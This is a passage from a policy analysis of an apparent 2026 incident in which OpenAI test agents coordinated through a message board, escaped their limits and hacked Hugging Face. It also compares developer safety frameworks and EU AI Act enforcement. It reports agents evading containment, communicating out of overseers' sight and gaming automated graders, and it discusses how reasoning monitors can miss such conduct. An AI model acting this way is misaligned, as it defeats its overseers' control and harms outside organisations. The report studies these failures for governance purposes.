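| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything running on the research model's family has been shut down |
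| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from that family |

OpenAI therefore detected the agents eleven days after they reached the internet on 8 July, and eight days after the break-in began. The attack did not last longer partly because of luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so it could not have stopped them in response.

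The most important date is probably 27 June. Staff had found the message board, knew which test the agents came from and could have stopped the run, but they wrongly judged that they did not need to. When OpenAI investigated the outage a week later, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not appreciate that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The agents had not talked anyone out of acting, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders.

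Stopping the agents took time even after OpenAI decided to act. OpenAI took the first steps to halt the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, and in that time agents took over more of its own research systems. Shutting down the whole model family took until 29 July, even though OpenAI controlled the machines.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. It had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Limits based only on a model's capabilities can hinder people responding to an emergency.

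### Delays in telling others

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it linked them to the break-in. In a separate incident in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

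The delay matters even if the damage was small. Until September the government could not check for itself what the agent had reached, tell patients or demand that OpenAI restrict its agents. A government's power to halt an AI system is of little use if only the company knows that something has gone wrong. According to BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the bill would require companies to report incidents.

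On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Both sides can draw on OpenAI's August report. The report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. But it records the warnings in May and June, and accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

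### Would a limit on task length have helped?

A rule that applied above a certain time horizon would probably not have helped much. It would first have needed a measurement, and METR publishes horizons only for public models, while the research model was unreleased. Lawmakers could require developers to measure internal models as well, but ExploitGym was one of the tests that OpenAI used to find out what its models could do, so any limit that begins only after testing would have come too late.

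Even if the rule had applied, it is unclear what authority it would have removed. The agents already had very little. They were allowed to attack one program through one weakness, but not to contact each other or use the internet. OpenAI needed barriers that would hold when agents ignored their instructions, and narrower instructions would not have provided them.

There is a stronger case for capping how long each agent could run. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. A cap would also limit authority directly, without requiring an estimate of the agent's time horizon. But the agents could hand their work on to other agents, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Proposed autonomy levels can also fail to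 account for what agents can do as a group if they grade each agent separately.

The number of agents probably mattered a lot. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board that others will join, and 20,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts such a board is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000, or about 86%. These figures are invented, but agents in the July tests did start two boards separately within about six hours.

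In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut agents' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. If safeguards reduced the chance in the example to 1 in a million, the risk with 20,000 agents would fall to about 2%, but with a million agents it would rise to 63%.

Access was the other main weakness, since a single shared service let agents find each other and gave them a route out. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of risky tests and added separate layers of network controls. These changes should help, but researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. How strong the barriers must be therefore still depends on the agents' capability. The abilities that mattered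 most in this incident were hacking and cooperation, and a time horizon does not measure cooperation.

Monitoring might have made the biggest difference. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outside investigator has confirmed this, and an alert alone would not have been enough, as 27 June showed. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. If the 30-minute rule had applied on 27 June and covered the alert, the on-call team would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

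This kind of monitoring depends on agents writing their plans down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that, without written reasoning, OpenAI's newer model has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. An attack lasting several days would still leave plenty of written reasoning to read, but a monitor that relies on it could miss the attack's shorter steps.

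## The capability thresholds AI developers set for themselves

OpenAI already had a written policy on dangerous capabilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Google and Anthropic have such policies too, and laws in California and the European Union now call for something similar. Each policy sets capability tiers, or levels of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply. These tiers are the closest that leading developers come to tightening limits as ability grows, but the policies mostly govern who can get hold of a model and only occasionally what the model may do.

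### How Google decides whether to release a model

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, applies to models built by Google DeepMind. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area of AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend). In each area, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and sets a critical capability level at the minimum abilities the model would need. For weapons and misalignment, Google also sets a lower "tracked" level, at which the harm would be significant but not severe.

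Suppose Google trains a model that is unusually good at changing people's minds. Before the first release outside the company, testers run early-warning evaluations based on specific harmful scenarios. If the results pass an alert threshold, set a little below the critical level, Google takes this as a sign that its models may reach that level before the next full assessment. It then studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google thinks the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can reset the alert threshold instead. Resetting it is sensible if it was set too low, but Google makes that decision about its own model.

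Security safeguards make the weights harder to steal or alter. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse some requests, monitoring its use and verifying users' identities. For a model at a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the severe risks are now acceptably low. A Google governance body then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rival models already offer.

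For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google requires this judgement about deployment safeguards only before an external release. It can keep training the model and using it internally without that judgement. Such a rule would not have covered the internal tests that led to the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Google's levels for manipulation and stealth

A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google calls the level exploratory and sets no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a 14-point shift after one conversation, as in the British experiments, would count as substantial.

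The recommended protection is "security level 2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to level 2 of a scale by the research organisation RAND. Google does not go higher because it believes that manipulation does its harm more slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It therefore considers security measures that would greatly hinder innovation hard to justify.

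Those reasons are plausible for a propaganda campaign, which journalists and opponents have weeks to answer, but weaker when a hospital manager reads an agent's memo and signs a contract the same afternoon. However, Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model against other people. An agent that persuades its own supervisor without a human directing it fits better under the separate level for stealth and situational awareness.

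One of Google's tracked levels combines two abilities: situational awareness, which is finding and using relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs, and stealth, which is getting around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when these abilities are strong enough that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including the risk from high-stakes internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, which might include monitoring the model's written reasoning or restricting what the model can reach and do ("limiting affordances").

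Limiting affordances restricts a model's authority, but it is only one of Google's options. Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. That judgement is hardest to make for these models, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

### OpenAI and Anthropic draw the lines elsewhere

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would handle the risk through rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products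 for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Persuasion probably did worse on the last criterion because it works slowly. Google makes a similar point about speed, but keeps the level and asks for less security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but did not think this excused the company. The old framework's highest persuasion level described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and it would be odd to stop watching for that ability.

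OpenAI put long-range autonomy and the ability to undermine safeguards in a weaker "research" category. No level of either ability triggers safeguards, because OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for them. Both look like strong candidates for a stricter category, since the July agents kept going for days and worked around the barriers meant to contain them.

Manipulation returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations. The framework defines three tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. The framework sets no tiers for manipulation because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The persuasion experiments lend this some support,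 since instructions and reply-selecting software changed the results so much. But with monitoring after release, some users are exposed to manipulation before it is detected.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no persuasion threshold either. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". The last covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and this last one depends on both. An agent with no access to sensitive assets would stay below it however capable it was, so an organisation could avoid crossing it by withholding authority.

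The obligations attached to this threshold are less firm than its definition. Anthropic promises to report on such systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring, but only recommends, as part of its proposals for the whole industry, restricting what they can access. It expects to keep following its industry recommendations for this threshold but does not guarantee that it will.

### Which versions apply, and why they changed

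Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when it classified its Astra model in September, although it had announced a rewrite in August. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains both of Google's latest revisions. The table covers changes since March 2025.

| Version | Main change | Company's reason |
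|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Dropped persuasion and created research categories | To focus on risks that meet its criteria |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main risks lie elsewhere |
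| Google 3.0, September 2025 | Added manipulation and widened its rules on misalignment | To apply its manipulation research, and because models might resist direction or shutdown |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Separated its own plans from advice to the industry | One company cannot keep total risk low alone |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Defined faster AI progress and restated its freedom to pause | Readers had found the wording unclear |
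| Google 3.1, April 2026 | Added tracked levels and raised recommended security | To spot lesser risks sooner and guard against insiders and non-state attackers |
| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | None in the changelog |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Revised a biological and chemical weapons threshold | To match the threat more closely |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold and let fewer staff see full risk reports | To capture runaway acceleration and protect sensitive information |

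The largest retreat was Anthropic's, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The company now argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still publishes the measures it thinks safety would require across the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

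In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, prefers honesty about these constraints to promises a company won't keep. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

At OpenAI, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The company first had to apply the stricter rule in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company restricted network and tool access for its more capable models and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of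 Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

This is the best example of a developer narrowing a system's authority because its capability had grown. The threshold may not be the only reason for the restrictions, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in alongside Astra's test results. The restrictions were also expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

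Constantin also reported that no such monitoring had covered the model that escaped in July because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated its capabilities. A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate fails when the estimate is too low, and nobody notices the error until something goes wrong.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Double the normal rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if the effective scale of training normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate.

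On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but outsiders can do little to check them because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

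For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, which an AI system would search for suspicious behaviour, deeper tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its risk reports. These measures would make misconduct easier to notice, but none directly reduces what Claude may do without a person's approval. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Its policy leaves it free to pause, but does not list a pause among the planned measures for this threshold.

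A threshold could delay the hospital's access to a new model or bring stricter monitoring of its account. Once the model was in use, the purchasing agent could still have permission to order 4,000 vials by itself.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Google can consider what other models are on the market when it decides whether to accept a misuse risk. If a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, attackers can already use it, so releasing Google's model adds little danger. Google may also accept lower security for its model weights if comparable models have the same level of protection.

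The reasoning is sound for one company assessing one release, but it can badly underestimate the total risk when every company uses it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic attack is zero if nobody releases a certain kind of model, 10% if one company does, and 11% if two do. Each of the two companies can correctly claim that, given the other's release, its own adds 1 percentage point. Together they have added 11 points, 9 of which neither company counts as its own.

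Google leaves rivals out of its deployment assessment for AI research and misalignment. That seems right, since a rival's persuasive agent doesn't protect a manager from the hospital's own agent.

OpenAI has a similar clause with more conditions. It must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this kind of comparison. Anthropic must also acknowledge when the absolute risk is high.

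Anthropic has also committed to delaying development in two situations. If it clearly leads in highly capable models, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. Both commitments depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

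### Who checks

The companies mostly check themselves. At Google, internal governance bodies make the decisions and consult outside experts when Google thinks it appropriate. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally do not specify how certain the company must be that the safeguards work. Without a required level of certainty, even an honest inspector would have trouble showing that OpenAI had broken its rules.

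Anthropic has gone furthest in inviting outside review. About once a year it commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, though not of whether the results were safe. It also let METR examine the private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold growth in a year (9^1.97), compared with 81-fold growth if progress had doubled in speed. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

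An outside reviewer could disagree in public, which is valuable. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster.

The rule for outside review also has a gap. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses the research threshold. In November it declared the threshold met but did not name a model, so it is unclear whether the duty has begun. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed laws that would require audits and "embedded evaluators", outside inspectors with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has already begun working with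 some.

### Testing the model or the whole product

All three companies attach most of their thresholds to models, but people use products that combine a model with other software. This added software, called scaffolding, can make a system more capable without changing the model. For example, software that selected replies raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. Cooperation between agents can also make a system more capable, as it did in July. Google accepts part of this argument, since it expects any acceleration of AI research to come from models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone".

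The companies reply that good tests already allow for scaffolding. Google tries to test models with the tools and computing time that real users will give them. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and adds a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out.

This answers the objection only if the developer can guess how much others will add. Suppose a company sets a critical level at 10 points of persuasion and an alert threshold at 8. Llama alone, at 6 points, would stay below the alert threshold, but with the selection software it would pass it. Testers would catch the problem if they tried that software, but they do not always do so. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including "best-of-N" (generating several answers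 and keeping the best), which is essentially what the researchers did with Llama.

A wider margin would catch more of these cases, but it would also treat many harmless models as dangerous. Retesting helps too, but developers mostly commit to it in response to changes they can see. Google runs a new full assessment when an updated model has gained significant abilities, and OpenAI revisits its risk report when changes to its own systems materially increase the risk. If the hospital connects an unchanged model to its payment system, neither condition clearly applies. Google's monitoring after release might detect an incident, but until something goes wrong, probably only the hospital knows that the agent can now spend money.

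## The European Union's risk tiers and power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act has rules for both organizations that use AI, such as hospitals, and the developers that build it. One set of rules covers high-risk uses, regardless of which model the product contains, and requires that a person can overrule or stop the system. Another covers the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how people use them. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can seek to have a model restricted or recalled.

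Only the second layer is in force. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law was published on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. The table takes the new dates from the trade body Leaseurope and the dates for general-purpose models from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

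| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

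### A person who can stop the system

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, but not buying medical supplies. A hospital's triage software will therefore need a way for staff to stop it, while its AI purchasing agent probably won't, however capable the underlying model is.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. In the fuller text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the interruption must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For triage software, that presumably means nurses can still see who is waiting and sort the patients themselves.

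*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers Article 14, the Act's human oversight requirement, alongside its requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Human oversight is meant to address the risks that persist despite those other requirements, which makes the overseer a last safeguard.

Overseers fail mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. Article 14 of the Act requires that overseers can remain aware of this bias, but awareness may not help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that the law concentrates on the companies that supply these systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a nurse with one minute per patient has little chance to question the software's ranking,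 even after a good training course.

According to the same article, the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can read the training slides but can't see whether the nurse had them in mind. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which would at least measure how often nurses catch them. If the hospital planted 40 wrong rankings and nurses corrected 10, it would know that its override worked in a quarter of those cases.

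Article 14 partly supports matching limits to authority, because it requires oversight to suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. But it sets no threshold for persuasiveness, and a system that explains itself more convincingly could easily make automation bias worse.

### Which models face the stricter duties

For general-purpose models, the strictest duties apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

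The computing power used to train a model is a crude proxy for its persuasiveness. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model from the persuasion experiments, has about 8 billion weights, and Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per weight per token, or about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations for this model. That is about a fourteenth of the threshold, yet with software that selected its replies, the model persuaded about as well as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

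The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice on safety expected the duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They suggest that the Commission raise the threshold or consider other thresholds based partly on capability.

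The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the Act. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code had 29 signatories when the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, set up a group to help them apply it. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed at all. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does so.

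### Persuasion and planning as sources of risk

The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* comes closer than any company policy to naming the two abilities at issue. Its Appendix 1.3.1 lists 14 capabilities that developers should treat as potential sources of systemic risk, including the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive" and "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". The list also includes operating autonomously and evading human oversight.

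A separate list covers a model's circumstances, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and its interactions with other AI systems. The Code therefore treats capability and authority as different contributors to the same risk. A developer could reduce the risk by restricting either, but the Code's examples of safety measures are mostly filtering, refusals, monitoring and staged access to the model, and none requires a person to approve certain actions.

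Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The July break-in only partly fits this definition. OpenAI's agents ignored their limits, and OpenAI needed ten days from the alert on 19 July to shut down the last known version of the research model, but it did succeed.

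Harmful manipulation is the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It can target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". The second group could include an official who decides whether a model is safe, and perhaps a hospital manager who approves an agent's contracts.

The definition emphasizes multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot detect. In the persuasion experiments, open conversations worked far better than covert argument, and tailoring arguments to the individual added little. A developer that tested mainly for hidden or tailored influence would therefore miss most of the persuasive effect.

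### How a more persuasive model moves through the Code

Imagine a model on the European market that moves people 9 points along a 100-point scale of agreement. The developer trains it further, and the effect rises to 16 points. (These figures, and the tiers below, are invented.)

The developer should notice the change through light tests at "trigger points", such as a certain amount of additional training. It chooses these points itself and has to justify them. It must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the improved version.

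The assessment starts with scenarios written by the developer. Manipulation is always on the list of risks, but the developer decides which scenarios to write about it. It might write one about a referendum and none about an agent that talks managers into bad contracts. Its testers may then never look for the second problem. Once the scenarios are written, the developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. These estimates can be verbal ratings such as "moderate".

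Next, the developer sets risk tiers, which Measure 4.1 of the Code requires for each of the four listed risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. No law or regulator sets the thresholds. This developer starts its top tier at 20 points and decides that a model in that tier would be too risky to release without more safeguards.

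The developer also has to add a safety margin, partly because tests can fail to reveal everything a model can do. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Reply-selecting software raised Llama's effect by 3 points, which was an increase of half. If the developer added 3 points to its own result of 16, it would get 19, just below the top tier. If it increased its result by half instead, it would get 24, and the model would be in the top tier.

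Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If they are not, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again. Suppose the developer caps the length of replies and the measured effect falls to 11 points. Even with the larger margin, which brings the figure to 16.5, the developer can release the model.

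The AI Office learns of all this fairly late, and the developer does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The developer must settle its general framework, including the tiers, at least two weeks before release, then give the Office access to it within five business days. Its report on the model is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office agrees and receives an interim version.

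Leaving the number to developers is defensible. Persuasive effects vary with the subject, the instructions and even the units, so a figure fixed in law would probably be wrong and would certainly be slow to change. The Code at least makes each company write down its reasoning, which the Office can challenge. But an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results.

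Companies have made wide use of this freedom. Google's level for manipulation has no number, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no manipulation tiers. This omission is hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which allows other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI could reply that the Act lets companies comply by means other than the Code, but it would then have to show that monitoring after release works equally well.

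The Code improves on the companies' policies in one respect. A material change in how people use a model, or in the systems they connect it to, is a reason for the developer to update its report. In principle this covers the hospital that lets its agent spend money, but connecting one hospital's payment system would probably not count as a material change for a model with millions of users.

### How quickly a developer must report an incident

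When a model has caused serious harm, or probably has, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time after learning that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
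| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has dealt with the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

Under the five-day limit, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the July break-in, because it linked the attack to its agents on 20 July. By then two weeks had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face. A company that monitors its models badly therefore gets a later deadline, although its poor monitoring may break other parts of the Code. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, well inside the limit. Even so, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet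 Yicai.

In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report. The Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv adds that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident has to be to qualify.

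Manipulation fits these deadlines poorly because, unlike a break-in, it may have no clear date or victim who notices. If an AI purchasing agent gradually persuaded managers at fifty hospitals to sign poor contracts, a year might pass before anyone had an incident to report.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission has increasingly severe powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and require access to it. The Act's preamble allows independent experts to carry out these evaluations for the AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*).

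The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore seek an urgent recall without finishing an evaluation, though it might struggle to show that the recall was necessary.

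Before making a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under the third paragraph of *Article 93*, the company can offer commitments during these talks, which gives it a way to avoid a recall by agreeing to something milder.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, and the same definitions presumably apply to models. Withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also affects existing users, because the product is returned to its supplier, taken out of service or disabled. Neither shuts down every running copy. The developer could keep using the model internally and selling it outside Europe, and copies of open weights already downloaded would be even harder to reach.

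A company that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million. For one with €100 million in sales, 3% would be €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

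### What the Commission has done so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the letters went to more than thirty companies.

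The Commission's language has been tougher. On 11 September its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). News emerged in October that the AI Office had sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

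Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

Four months is not long for a regulator, and requests for information are a normal first step. Staffing may be a bigger problem. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The Code's lead drafters had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring to compete for technical experts.

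### Models that never reached the market

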